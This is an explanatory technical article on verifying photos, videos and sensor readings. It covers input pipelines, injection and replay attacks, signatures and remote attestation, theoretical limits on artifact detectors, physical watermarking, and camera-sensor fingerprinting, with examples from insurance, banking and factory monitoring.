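# Why detecting fakes at the output fails when an adversary controls the input, and what attestation can add

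## How a recording or sensor reading reaches the person who must judge it

Media authentication means establishing where a photograph, video or sound recording came from and whether anyone has altered it since. Readings from instruments such as thermometers, power meters and motion detectors raise the same problem, because somebody elsewhere has to accept or reject them. The verifier is the person or automated system that makes that decision.

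Verifiers have two main sources of evidence. One is an artifact detector, software that searches the finished file for traces of synthesis or editing. The other is proof of how the data was produced, which can be a signature that the camera added at capture or a signed report by the device on its own hardware and software (remote attestation). Demand for such proof has grown as generated images have improved. When Apple (2026) announced a verified-photography mode for the iPhone, it argued that a photorealistic look can no longer establish that an event took place.

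A detector can examine only the final output. If someone puts a false scene in front of the lens, or false pixels into the phone, the phone's own hardware and software can process that input as usual and produce a file in the ordinary way. So before choosing a check, it helps to know what route the data took and who had access to it along the way.

### From the scene to the verdict

Suppose a tenant films water coming through a ceiling and sends the clip to an insurer, where a claims handler must decide whether to pay. The input pipeline is everything the data passes through between the ceiling and the handler. It starts at the lens, which takes in light from whatever is in front of it, so the tenant can stage a leak with a bucket or point the phone at a screen showing somebody else's ceiling. Neither trick requires access to the inside of the phone, and every later stage will work normally.

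The sensor, a chip that turns light into numbers, comes next. Only a dishonest supplier, or someone who opens the phone and swaps the part, can substitute data here. In most phones the numbers carry no mark of the chip that produced them. In Apple's new mode, however, the sensor signs the pixel data immediately after capture, before passing the image on, according to TechSpot's *Apple details how the iPhone 18 Pro can cryptographically prove a photo* (2026).

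The numbers travel from the sensor to the image processor over a short internal link. *Signing Right Away* (Jang, 2025) describes this link as a weak point in nearly all phones and cameras, because the usual protocol neither encrypts the pixel stream nor authenticates its source. Someone with physical access to the phone's internals could supply other pixels, and the processor would treat them as the camera's. That access is easier to get when the forger owns the phone, as the tenant does. In Jang's proposed fix, which resembles an existing industry framework for car cameras, the sensor and processor authenticate each other, and each frame carries a code and a counter so that the processor can reject altered or repeated frames.

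The image processor turns the raw numbers into a viewable picture by correcting colour, adjusting tones and compressing the result. The manufacturer controls its firmware, and so does anyone who manages to replace it. *The Birthmark Standard* (2026), a proposal for authenticating photographs, assumes that camera makers process images honestly and protect their firmware. It adds a heuristic check for unusual deviations, with no cryptographic guarantee. Apple avoids relying on the phone at this stage. The phone uploads the signed raw data to Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers, which develop the picture (Husain and Nguyen, *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, 2026).

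The operating system then hands the frames to apps, and its administrator, who on most PCs is the owner, can change what the apps receive. In the Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) point out that a PC's administrator can replace, modify or debug any program on the machine, including one that writes and signs a file's provenance record. They consider the problem "relatively tractable" on current phones, because Android and iOS can detect a device whose owner has removed the built-in restrictions, and can shield an app from both the owner and other apps.

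Fake data can also enter through the app that records the clip and perhaps signs it. The app's developer could substitute data, and so could a user running an altered copy. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) warns that an attacker who gains control of signing software can forge a signature on any image.

After that the clip crosses a network. NIST's *Glossary*, which the US standards institute publishes with its digital identity guidelines, treats networks by default as open to eavesdropping and impersonation at any point between the parties. Encryption protects against much of this, but it doesn't stop well-meaning intermediaries from altering the file. Young and colleagues note that some social media sites strip a file's metadata on upload, so a genuine clip may reach the insurer without the record that would have supported it. Young and colleagues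 also count the checking software as a target, because malware on the handler's computer could intercept the result of a check and change it.

A temperature reading takes a similar path from probe to control room, with fewer stages and no picture for anyone to look at.

### Presentation, injection and replay

Security standards name the main ways to feed a system false data. In a presentation attack, someone shows a real camera or other sensor something false, for example by holding a colleague's printed photograph up to a face-recognition door lock. In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the sensor and inserts false data into the pipeline behind it. For example, when a bank's app asks a new customer for a live video of their face, an attacker may send it a prepared clip in place of the webcam's pictures.

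*Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), a specification from the European standards committee CEN, places presentation attacks at the capture device and injection attacks in the data flow after it, before the software extracts features from the sample. The international standard for presentation attacks, ISO/IEC 30107, describes nine points at which someone could attack a biometric system, but its scope ends at the capture device. This matters to buyers because a face-recognition product can pass every test in that standard without being tested against injection. CEN wrote its specification because no national or international standard for injection existed.

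Replay means passing off an old genuine recording or message as a new one. For example, a tenant might send the insurer a video of last year's leak, which has already been repaired and paid for. The tenant can film the old video from a screen or feed it in behind the camera. If the tenant sends the original file, an artifact detector has nothing to find, because every pixel is authentic.

### Three questions that people often confuse

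"Is this video real?" can mean at least three things. The handler may want to know whether anyone synthesised or edited the file, whether it has changed since somebody signed it, or whether this sensor observed this scene at this time. The answers can easily differ. The video of last year's leak is unedited and unchanged since it was signed, but it shows the wrong event. When an editor crops a newspaper photograph, the camera's original signature no longer matches the file, even though the camera did record the scene.

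Artifact detectors address only synthesis and editing, and they return an estimate. Even a correct "yes" may be of little use to the handler. Young and colleagues observe that phones now apply AI touch-ups without the user noticing. A detector can therefore be right about the editing even though the ceiling leaked just as the tenant described.

A signature can show whether a file has changed since it was signed. C2PA manifests, the signed records of origin and edits that a growing number of cameras attach to their files, rely on such signatures, so they guarantee nothing about what happened before signing. Young and colleagues write that a validated record does not prove that the content is true, and that how far to trust the content depends on how far one trusts the signer.

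The handler usually wants to know whether a particular sensor observed a particular scene at a particular time, which is the hardest claim to establish. Attestation partly supports it by identifying the device and the software that handled the data, and signed timestamps or a challenge from the verifier can narrow down the time. Apple promises "a real photograph, captured by a real sensor in an iPhone camera" within a specific period. That is close to the full claim, but it doesn't establish that the sensor observed the scene itself, because the camera could have photographed a television showing it.

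### Hashes, signatures and certificates

Signatures and attestation both use a small set of cryptographic tools. A hash function computes a short string, called a hash, from a file of any size. Changing a single pixel in an image changes its hash, and nobody has a practical way to construct another file with the same hash as a given one. Two parties can therefore check whether they hold the same file by comparing hashes. Anyone can compute a hash, so it doesn't show who made the file.

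A digital signature links a file to a source. The signer has two related keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the other. Only the private key can produce a valid signature, usually over the file's hash, and anyone with the public key can check it. By NIST's definition, a signature protects authenticity and integrity, and makes it hard for the signer to deny having signed. It doesn't keep the file confidential or prevent replay, so someone can present last year's video as new and its signature will still be valid.

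Signatures can also cover other signatures, as in Apple's capture mode. Husain and Nguyen write the sensor's signature as σ_S = Sign(R ∥ h), where R is the raw pixels, h is a hash of timestamp and device records, and ∥ joins the two. The Secure Enclave, an isolated security processor in the phone, then uses a different key to compute σ_E = Sign(H(σ_S) ∥ M), where H is a hash function and M is selected camera metadata. Replacing the pixels invalidates σ_S, and replacing σ_S invalidates σ_E.

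A public key is just a number, so the verifier needs a reason to connect it with a particular phone or company. A certificate provides that reason because in it a certificate authority uses its own private key to sign a statement that the public key belongs to a given holder. Another authority may have certified the first one, and the chain ends at a trust anchor, a key that the verifier trusts because it came built into the verifier's hardware or software or arrived by a separate secure route.

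If a thief copies a private key, the thief's signatures will pass the same mathematical test as the owner's. The authority can then revoke the certificate, which means declaring it invalid before it expires. Revocation helps only if someone notices and reports the theft and the verifier then checks the certificate's current status.

### Remote attestation, step by step

A signature from the tenant's phone would mean little if every program on the phone could produce one. Many devices therefore keep keys and sensitive code in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor that the hardware isolates from the main operating system. In Jang's proposed design, the phone generates and keeps its private signing key inside the TEE, where it also develops and signs the picture.

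Remote attestation lets a distant verifier check that such an arrangement is in place. The general account is *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in January 2023. At the factory, the manufacturer installs an attestation key or has the chip generate one, and issues a certificate for it. The verifier also needs reference values, which are the measurements that approved software should produce. The exchange then runs as follows.

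1. The verifier sends the device a nonce, a fresh random value that nobody could have predicted.
2. The device measures its software. A measurement is typically a hash of a program's code and configuration, and devices often take measurements in layers. Code in read-only memory measures the bootloader before starting it, and the bootloader does the same for the core of the operating system. Nothing measures the read-only code at the bottom, so the manufacturer has to vouch for it.
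3. An isolated component signs the measurements together with the nonce. The software under measurement must have no access to the key, or it could write itself a clean report.
4. The verifier checks the report. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, lists the tests: the signature is valid under the manufacturer's certificate chain, the measurement matches a trusted reference, and the nonce is fresh.

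If the report passes, the verifier has evidence that a genuine device started up with approved software and signed the report after the nonce went out. Whether that is enough depends on policy. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that would want to admit only the laptops it owns to its network, not every healthy laptop from a given manufacturer.

The report the insurer receives still describes only the phone. To link the report to the clip, the approved software has to sign the clip's hash with a key that the attestation covers.

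### What a valid report leaves open

The nonce shows that the signature is recent, but it doesn't show when the device took the measurements. Birkholz and colleagues note that a device may take its measurements at startup, store them, and sign them only when a nonce arrives. *Freshness Nonces for Remote Attestation* (Tschofenig, 2026) makes the same point with a bootloader, whose measurement changes when somebody updates the bootloader, not when a verifier makes a new request. If an attacker takes over a program after the device has measured it, the old measurement can still match the expected value.

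A measurement also identifies software without showing what the software does. Husain and Nguyen demonstrated this with a small-scale model of Apple's photo-developing service. They authorised two versions of the server program, which passed the same attestation checks and returned byte-for-byte identical files for each of 27 photographs. But one version also kept about 48 kilobytes of data from each photograph, from which the experimenters could reconstruct a 64-by-64-pixel copy almost perfectly. They do not suggest that Apple does this. They argue that a verifier who wants to rule out such copying must examine the program or trust someone who has. They quote Haldar, Chandra and Franz, who wrote in 2004 that cryptography "is not suitable for certifying behavior".

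The largest gap is in the data that the approved software receives. As Jang observes, a signing app on an ordinary phone can establish that it received and signed certain pixels, but it cannot check that they came from the camera. Software that works as intended will still produce a valid signature over false pixels. Young and colleagues warn that secure signing must account for whatever enters the protected environment. On a PC, this may require secure channels from the sensors and tight limits on which programs can call the signing component.

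The same gap exists in systems that don't use cameras. Bicakci designed a system in which a language model inside a TEE helps a funding agency score grant proposals. Software outside the TEE converts each proposal into plain text, so the system records a hash of the original file and a hash of the converted text, which an auditor can use to check for tampering during conversion. The hashes can't show whether the applicant's preliminary results are real.

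With a signing sensor, an authenticated internal link and an attested app, the insurer could rule out most substitutions inside the tenant's phone. A phone pointed at a television would still pass these checks, because its sensor recorded the light from the screen and its software ran as approved.

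## Finding out who controls the input, and what that does to any check on the output

A forger may not need to tamper with the phone's internals, so the verifier has to work out where a dishonest person could put something false into the pipeline, and then what evidence of it could remain in the finished file.

### Drawing up a control map

A control map lists the stages of the input pipeline, from the scene to the verifier's own computer, and shows who controls each one, including anyone who could take control with the money and skill that the stakes would justify. It also shows whose dishonesty would do the damage and marks the earliest stage that person can reach.

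The earliest stage the adversary can reach matters because every later stage will treat the false data as ordinary input. A device's signature can expose tampering at that stage only if the device signs the data beforehand, since a later signature covers whatever the adversary put in. The verifier should also note any later stages the adversary can reach, because forging there may be easier, but blocking only those leaves the earliest stage open to attack.

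Here are maps for a news photo, a remote identity check and a factory sensor.

| Stage | Freelancer's news photo | Bank's remote identity check | Factory thermometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | Freelancer and people present | Applicant | Plant staff |
| Sensor and internal link | Camera maker; freelancer, by opening the camera | Device maker; applicant, by opening the device | Instrument maker; plant technicians |
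| Processor and operating system | Camera maker | Applicant on a PC; mainly the maker on a phone | Instrument maker |
| App | Maker of the editing software; freelancer | Bank; applicant, if able to alter the app | Supplier of the control software |
| Network | Internet providers and platforms | Applicant's provider; applicant at home | Plant's IT department; intruder |
| Verifier's computer | Newspaper | Bank | Plant operator |
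| Suspected adversary | Freelancer | Applicant | Intruder on the plant's network |
| First stage within reach | Scene | Scene | Network |

The newspaper has to work out which stages an adversary could control separately for each suspect. If it suspects the freelancer, a signing camera can't settle the matter, because the freelancer may have staged the event. The picture desk would do better to look for other photographs of the same street. If the newspaper trusts the freelancer but worries that somebody altered the picture as it passed through social media, the camera's signature is strong evidence, because the first stage that person could reach is the network, after the camera had signed the picture.

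In the identity check, nearly all the evidence passes through equipment that belongs to the applicant, who is the person under suspicion. A phone protects the bank better than a PC does, but the applicant still chooses what to put in front of the camera.

The factory intruder can't touch the thermometer but can replace its readings on their way to the control room, so a thermometer that signs its readings would help. If the plant instead suspects a technician with access to the probe, the technician could change what the probe measures, and the thermometer would sign an accurate measurement of the wrong thing.

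### How much a file can give away

When the verifier has only the finished file, there is an exact limit on what any detector can do. Picture genuine files as random draws from one probability distribution, P, and fakes as draws from another, Q, so that P(x) is the chance that a genuine file is exactly x. The total variation distance (TV) between them is half the sum of the differences over all possible files:

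TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

TV is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when no file could come from both.

Let d(x), a number from 0 to 1, be the probability that a detector flags file x as fake. Its true positive rate (TPR), the share of fakes it catches, is Σ Q(x)d(x). Its false positive rate (FPR), the share of genuine files it flags by mistake, is Σ P(x)d(x). Subtracting one from the other gives

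TPR − FPR = Σ d(x)[Q(x) − P(x)] ≤ TV(P, Q).

To see why the inequality holds, consider how to make the sum as large as possible. The best choice is to flag every file that is likelier to turn up among fakes than among genuine files, and no others. The sum is then the total amount by which Q exceeds P. Both distributions add up to 1, so P exceeds Q elsewhere by the same total, and each total is half the sum of absolute differences, which is TV. Therefore

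TPR ≤ FPR + TV.

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) derives this result from Le Cam's lemma, a standard statistical theorem that the rates of false alarms and missed fakes add up to at least 1 − TV.

Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random fake above a random genuine file. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC is also the area under the curve of TPR against FPR as the alarm threshold varies. That curve can't rise above FPR + TV, or above 1, and the area under this ceiling gives

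AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2.

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved the bound for AI-written text and noted that it holds for any two distributions.

Suppose the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of genuine and fake files is 0.1. If the verifier tolerates false alarms on 1% of genuine files, the detector can catch at most 11% of fakes, and its AUROC can't exceed 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595. When half the files are fake, *Rethinking Visual Provenance* (2026) gives the lowest possible error rate as (1 − TV)/2, which is 45% here, compared with 50% for random guessing.

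An ideal detector can reach these limits in a simple case. Suppose one fake in ten has a flaw that no genuine file has, one genuine file in ten has a detail that no fake has, and the remaining fakes and genuine files can't be told apart. The ideal detector flags every file with the flaw, none with the detail, and a random share of the rest. If that share is one in 90, the detector raises false alarms on 1% of genuine files and catches 11% of fakes. Other pairs of distributions with the same TV can be harder to tell apart.

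A useful detector needs a much larger distance. Sadasivan and colleagues point out that catching 90% of fakes while falsely flagging 1% of genuine files requires a total variation distance (TV) of at least 0.89.

So far the argument has treated "genuine" as a single known distribution. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, drops that assumption for student essays, because students write differently and the marker doesn't know how a given student writes. If a university wants no student to face more than a 1% risk of false accusation, the detector's TPR can't exceed 0.01 plus the distance between AI text and the writing of the student closest to it. If that distance is 0.05, the detector catches at most 6% of AI-written essays.

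Garland also calculates how much honest work a detector must wrongly flag to achieve a high catch rate. If a tenth of students write within 0.05 of AI text, a detector that catches 80% of AI essays must wrongly flag at least 0.10 × (0.80 − 0.05) = 7.5% of honest work on average, though these figures are illustrative. Cameras present a similar problem. A phone that retouches pictures automatically may produce genuine files that are closer to generated ones than another phone's are, and the insurer may not know how the tenant's phone processes pictures.

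### Why more control makes detection harder

TV depends on what the adversary does, and an adversary can choose among many ways to make a fake. Yao (2026), in *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?*, builds that choice into the mathematics. An adversary starts with images from one source and may edit them within set limits, hoping that the verifier will accept them as coming from another source, such as a real camera. The verifier wants genuine camera images to score higher on average than any collection of edited ones. Yao proves that the largest gap any image-only verifier can guarantee is

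the minimum of TV(T, Q), over every distribution Q that the adversary can produce,

where T is the distribution of images from the source that the adversary wants to imitate. For a fixed Q, the best possible gap is just the TV, by the argument above. The harder part of the proof shows that the verifier loses nothing by having to commit to one scoring rule before the adversary picks Q.

The bound depends on which stages of the control map the adversary can access. Access to another stage adds to the distributions they can produce, so the bound, which is a minimum over those distributions, can only stay the same or fall. If it falls to zero, no image-only detector can guarantee any separation, whatever its design or training data. Keeping the detector secret may make it harder for an adversary to learn how to beat it, but does not raise the bound.

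Yao confirmed the equality by computer on a toy space of 64 possible images. Nobody knows the minimum distance for realistic photographs. Even a large minimum distance wouldn't make a particular detector safe, because the detector might miss evidence that is there.

### Replay gives the detector nothing to find

A generated fake may contain traces of the generator that a verifier can detect, but a replayed genuine video has no such traces. Suppose the insurer receives many genuine videos of leaking ceilings, and this year's look much like last year's. A tenant who submits the original file of last year's leak is submitting a draw from the genuine distribution. P and Q are then the same, TV is zero, and a detector flags replays exactly as often as it flags honest claims.

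Better detectors do not help, because the argument does not depend on how good image generators are. In *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection*, Aczel, Vettor and colleagues (2025) proved that when generated and real images have the same distribution, no detector can beat always guessing the more common class. They had a perfect generator in mind, but replay produces the same situation with an ordinary camera and some time.

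The argument assumes that old and new recordings are alike. If last year's video shows snow at the window and the tenant files the claim in July, the insurer can reject it. But to do so, the insurer needs to know the date and the weather, which an artifact detector doesn't have. The tenant may also leave traces by filming the old video from a screen.

Control engineers studied the same problem in factories. A common detector, called χ² (chi-squared), predicts each sensor reading from the plant's earlier behaviour and the commands it has received, and raises an alarm if the prediction errors are too large for ordinary noise to explain. An intruder can record the readings during normal operation and send them to the control room later, while the plant does something else. According to *Sequential detection of Replay attacks* (2020), the intruder doesn't need detailed knowledge of the plant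 or its control logic to do this.

*Co-Design of Watermarking and Robust Control for Security in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) explains why the alarm fails to catch replayed readings. The readings behave like the output of a second plant, identical to the first but delayed in time. The detector's predictions gradually come to track that imaginary plant, and the prediction errors settle into their usual distribution. From then on, the detector flags the replay only as often as it raises false alarms in normal operation.

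*Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems* (2021) shows an exception. If the mismatch between predictions and replayed readings grows over time, the detector will catch a long replay. A verifier can't count on this, because in the stable case the mismatch fades and the detector is useless.

### Information that breaks the tie

To detect a replay, the verifier needs information besides the recording, and the adversary must be unable to supply a matching version of that information. The verifier then compares distributions of pairs, each made up of a recording and the extra information. These distributions can be very different even when the distributions of the recordings alone are identical.

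A nonce can supply this difference if it is recorded during filming. Suppose the insurer sends a random 20-bit number just before filming, and every honest video includes it. An old video has less than a one-in-a-million chance of containing the right number, so the total variation distance between honest pairs and replayed pairs rises from zero to at least 1 − 2⁻²⁰. But if the tenant can add the number to the file afterwards, they can add it to last year's video too. Live video checks use challenges that the person or the scene must respond to, and those have their own weaknesses.

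A factory's controller can send the challenge through the plant itself by adding a small random signal, known as a physical watermark, to its commands and checking whether the sensor readings respond. The recording reflects the signal from when the intruder made it, not the current one. As a result, the prediction errors stay larger than usual during a replay, and the detection rate no longer falls to the false alarm rate.

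The random signal also disturbs the process a little. *An On-line Design of Physical Watermarks* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2018) treats the signal's strength as a trade-off between smooth control and quick detection, and gives a procedure for finding the best signal even when the operator doesn't know the plant's exact parameters. Other designs reduce the disturbance by adding the signal only part of the time. *Sequential detection of Replay attacks* also lists timestamps as a remedy that doesn't change the commands. An intruder who can rewrite a reading can probably rewrite its timestamp too, so the sensor would need to protect both.

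An independent channel is another source of information. The insurer might ask the water company for the building's usage that week, and the plant operator might compare the thermometer with a pressure gauge on the same tank. An adversary then has to falsify both records and keep them consistent. The control map shows whether the two channels are independent. If the thermometer and the gauge send their readings through the same compromised gateway, the intruder can replay recordings of both.

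A key that the adversary lacks can also separate honest data from forgeries. A signature alone doesn't prevent replay, so the device has to sign the recording together with the nonce, before the first stage that the adversary controls. In the factory, signing inside the thermometer meets that condition if the suspect is a network intruder. In the insurance claim, the tenant controls the scene itself, so no device can sign early enough. The insurer can use a signed nonce to rule out a file from last year, but needs an independent channel to rule out water thrown at the ceiling this morning.

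### Replies to the impossibility claim

For generated fakes, how strong the bound is depends on how small TV is in practice. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that TV shrinks as models improve. They compared text from four sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with the web text it was trained to imitate. To make TV easier to estimate, they sorted the model's vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of groups. The estimated TV fell steadily as the model grew. For images, *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026) argues that diffusion models, which build a picture by removing noise step by step, match real data better than an earlier family of generators did and leave fewer structured artifacts.

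The best evidence on the other side comes from Rafi, Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Statistical Indistinguishability Between Real and Fake Images*. They trained neural networks to separate real images from generated ones, then repeatedly removed detail and trained new networks on what remained. One experiment used 70,000 photographs of faces and as many fakes from each of three generators. With the pictures shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels, the best networks were still right 74% to 92% of the time, depending on the generator. With only the positions of 68 points on each face, accuracy was 75% to 78%. Accuracy fell close to chance only when almost nothing was left of the image, as when they reduced a face to a single pixel.

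Garland gives a formula by which an accuracy of a implies a TV of at least 2a − 1 when half the images are fake. Even for the tiny pictures, the 74% accuracy implies a TV between real and fake of at least about 0.48, far above the 0.1 in the worked example. Rafi and colleagues conclude that fake images differ from real ones much more than people tend to think.

But the experiment used generators from 2023 or earlier, and nobody was trying to fool the networks. Each network also had many examples from the generator it would be tested on. The experiment shows that the unaltered output of these generators was far from real photographs. It doesn't show how small that distance could be when an adversary can choose the generator, edit the result or submit a real photograph of something else.

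Aczel and colleagues found that detectability also depends on what the images show. They trained the same type of generator on 19 image collections, shrunk or padded to 32 by 32 pixels, and tested six detectors on each. They roughly measured complexity by how well each collection compressed. Average accuracy was 76% for simple greyscale pictures of clothing, 99% for skin lesions of medium complexity and 85% for varied photographs of food. Their explanation is that generators learn simple images almost perfectly and great variety hides their mistakes, while at medium complexity the mistakes are both common and visible.

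Results also depended on the detector. A large network that Aczel and colleagues retrained for the task scored at least 93% on every collection, so smaller detectors were missing evidence. Detection also became easier at higher resolution. They nevertheless expect detection to fail eventually, since generators can keep approaching the real distribution. If the pattern for simple images carries over to other kinds of data, fake factory readings could be hard to detect, because a steady temperature trace is very simple data.

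Chakraborty and colleagues reply differently to the impossibility claim. They accept the bound for a single item but point out that a verifier often has many items from the same source, such as all the posts from one social media account. The TV between collections of independent samples approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collections grow. In the example where one fake in ten has a telltale flaw, 22 fakes from the same forger would include at least one flawed file about 90% of the time. Subtler differences require more items, and the number they derive grows in proportion to 1/TV².

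Pooling many samples works well for a platform looking for bots. It helps an insurer less, because a claim may come with only one clip, and the frames of a clip are too similar to count as independent samples. Pooling also requires the total variation distance (TV) between genuine and fake inputs to be above zero. If an adversary replays recordings from the genuine distribution, a thousand recordings provide no more evidence of fraud than one, unless the verifier notices repeats or another pattern across them.

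In *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?*, Bai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that it is always possible to tell generated images from real ones. Their detector hides part of a picture and asks an image model to fill it in. The model should restore its own pictures more accurately than real photographs, because its own pictures fit the patterns it has learned. The theoretical argument assumes a "likelihood gap", meaning that, given the visible part, the model assigns a higher average log-probability to generated completions than to real ones, by more than some positive amount Δ. From this assumption they derive a positive lower limit on TV.

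The conclusion follows only if the gap exists, and the dispute is over whether it will persist as generators improve. Even a positive total variation distance may be too small to be useful. At a distance of 0.01, generated and real images are distinguishable in principle, but a detector with a 1% false alarm rate catches at most 2% of the fakes. The assumption also concerns only completions that a model generated, so it doesn't apply to an old genuine photograph.

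### What "fails" means

Yao explicitly rejects the conclusion that the theorem makes artifact detectors worthless. Many adversaries control only part of the pipeline, or lack the skill to use all the control they have. Someone who alters a news photo in transit, for example, has to work with the pixels the camera produced, and may leave a patch whose noise doesn't match its surroundings. In such cases TV stays above zero and a good detector can catch some of the fakes. Output checks fail against an adversary who controls the input in the sense that they cannot guarantee a result.

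The survey *Fully AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025) illustrates the difference with a puzzle. A diffusion model can take a real photograph and rebuild it with almost no change in content. If a detector passes the copy as real, then a generator can produce files that count as real. If it flags the copy because of some artifact, somebody can add that artifact to real photographs without changing what they show. The survey still considers detectors indispensable, because making a near-perfect fake takes a lot of computing and effort, and detection increases the amount needed.

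A flag on the tenant's clip can therefore justify a closer look by the claims handler. A clean result is weaker evidence. It may make crude synthesis less likely, but it does not change the odds of a replay.

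## Running artifact detectors and reading their results

An artifact detector usually returns a score between 0 and 1 and flags the file when the score passes a threshold. If it flags the tenant's clip, the claims handler has to decide how seriously to take the result, which depends on what the software looks for and how often it is wrong about similar files.

### Traces in the pixels and between frames

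Software can break a picture down into patterns that repeat at different scales, called frequencies. Gradual changes, such as a wall darkening towards a corner, are low-frequency, and fine texture is high-frequency. Many generators work on a small or compressed version of a picture and then enlarge it, which leaves faint, regular patterns. Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva (2026) explain in *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* that many detectors rely on such traces at high frequencies. These detectors do much worse on pictures from social media, because the sites shrink and compress uploads, which removes much of the high-frequency detail.

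A newer approach starts with a large general-purpose vision model, already trained on a huge collection of images. The model turns each picture into a list of numbers, called features. The developer leaves the model unchanged and trains only a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Cozzolino and colleagues trained one on 162,000 fakes from a single generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, and as many real photographs, then tested it on ten generators, nine of which it had not seen in training. The average AUROC was 0.988 with features from the largest version of DINOv3, a model pretrained on images alone. Lightly adapting the pretrained model raised it to 0.995.

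To find out what the detector was using, the experimenters used a diffusion model to add noise to real photographs and then remove it. Up to a fairly high noise level, the copies showed the same things as the originals, yet the detector's scores moved steadily towards "fake", so it can't have been relying mainly on visible mistakes such as impossible shadows. Further tests traced the difference largely to low and middle frequencies, which survive compression better than high ones. The detector held up well when the experimenters compressed or resized the pictures, but it missed more fakes when they blurred them strongly or added noise.

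Researchers still disagree about how much to adapt the pretrained model. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) notes that DINOv3 entries lead the latest robustness benchmark almost uniformly, but that studies of frozen and adapted models have reached opposite conclusions. *Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language Models for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) suggests that pretrained features might also help because some models learn from pictures paired with captions, which may mention that a picture is AI-generated.

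Pagon, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?*, used linear classifiers to question the benchmarks themselves. (A deepfake is a synthetic or manipulated recording realistic enough to give a false impression of what somebody did or said.) On a collection of videos from 31 generators, their classifier reached an average AUROC of 0.885, against 0.898 for the best specialised detector. They argue that if general-purpose features nearly solve a benchmark, a high score on it is poor evidence of forensic skill. The experiment by Cozzolino and colleagues suggests an explanation more favourable to the benchmarks, that general-purpose features capture real traces of synthesis. The scores of Pagon and colleagues' classifier also varied widely between generators, from 1.00 on the one whose fakes it had trained on to 0.63 on the hardest of the others.

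Video gives a detector more to work with, because a generator has to keep faces, lighting and movement consistent from one frame to the next. Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues (2026), in *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media*, describe detectors that look for flicker, odd blinking or lips that don't match the sound. Others estimate a person's pulse from tiny changes in skin colour as blood flows through the face. Compression, poor lighting and make-up can all hide the pulse, so Gazis and colleagues advise treating it only as supplementary evidence. The blinking, lip and pulse cues also require a visible face.

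### The camera sensor's fingerprint

Another kind of forensic test looks for signs of a particular camera. Tiny manufacturing flaws make each pixel on a sensor record slightly too much or too little light, by a proportion that stays fixed for that pixel. If the light reaching a pixel is X, the sensor records roughly X(1 + K) plus random noise, where K is that pixel's proportional error. The pattern of K across the sensor, known as photo response non-uniformity (PRNU), serves as the camera's fingerprint.

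Loison, Bammey and colleagues (2026), in *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones?*, set out the standard procedure. The examiner collects pictures from the known camera, uses software to make a smoothed copy D of each, and subtracts it from the original to get a residual R. For each pixel, the estimated error is

K̂ = Σ(R × D) / Σ(D²),

where the sums run over all the pictures. Random noise tends to cancel out, while the fixed pattern remains. The examiner then extracts the residual from the questioned picture and checks whether it correlates with the fingerprint. The usual score compares the squared correlation when the two patterns line up with its average when one of them is shifted.

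*PRNU-Bench* (2025) credits Lukáš and colleagues with first identifying cameras this way, and later researchers with making the method usable in forensic work by estimating the chance of a false match. According to *Apple's Synthetic Defocus Noise Pattern* (2025), a threshold of 60 gave one false alarm in 100,000 and detected 97.6% of true matches.

Phones have made such results less reliable because their image processing can add patterns that many phones share. The same paper found that Apple's portrait mode, which blurs the background artificially, can make pictures from different iPhones appear to match. *Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images* (2025) found a similar problem on several Samsung phones and showed that using raw images prevents the false matches.

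Loison and colleagues tested 30 recent phones from Apple, Google and Samsung, comparing each picture only with phones of the same model and software version. Scores for true and false matches overlapped substantially, especially on the iPhone 17 Pro Max, and a fixed threshold of 60 couldn't separate them. To correct for this, they subtracted from each score the picture's average score against other phones of the same kind. This improved the results, which suggests that the individual fingerprint survives. But they measured performance at a false positive rate of 5%, which they consider too high for forensic use, and some phone groups had only 40 false pairings to test.

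*Addressing deepfake issue in selfie-banking through camera-based authentication* (Mukherjee and Mohanty, 2025) proposes that a bank store the fingerprint of each customer's camera. In a small trial with three cameras, face-swap videos passed a simple test for eye movement and blinking but failed the fingerprint match. The margin was sometimes thin. A deepfake made from a photo taken on a laptop scored 45 against a threshold of 50, while a genuine picture from the same laptop scored 102. The scheme assumes that the attacker has no access to the customer's camera. It could help keep a stranger out of an existing account, but it would not stop a dishonest new applicant, who would register their own camera.

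The insurer has the same difficulty with the tenant. A fingerprint match could link the clip to the tenant's phone, but the phone would leave the same fingerprint on a video of last year's leak or of a television screen.

### How detectors cope with newer generators

Detectors have often done well on academic tests and badly on fakes from the internet. Deepfake-Eval-2024 is a collection of deepfakes that people shared on social media in 2024. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys, 2026) notes that on this collection, leading open-source detectors lost 45% to 50% of their AUROC compared with academic tests, and no commercial detector reached 90% accuracy.

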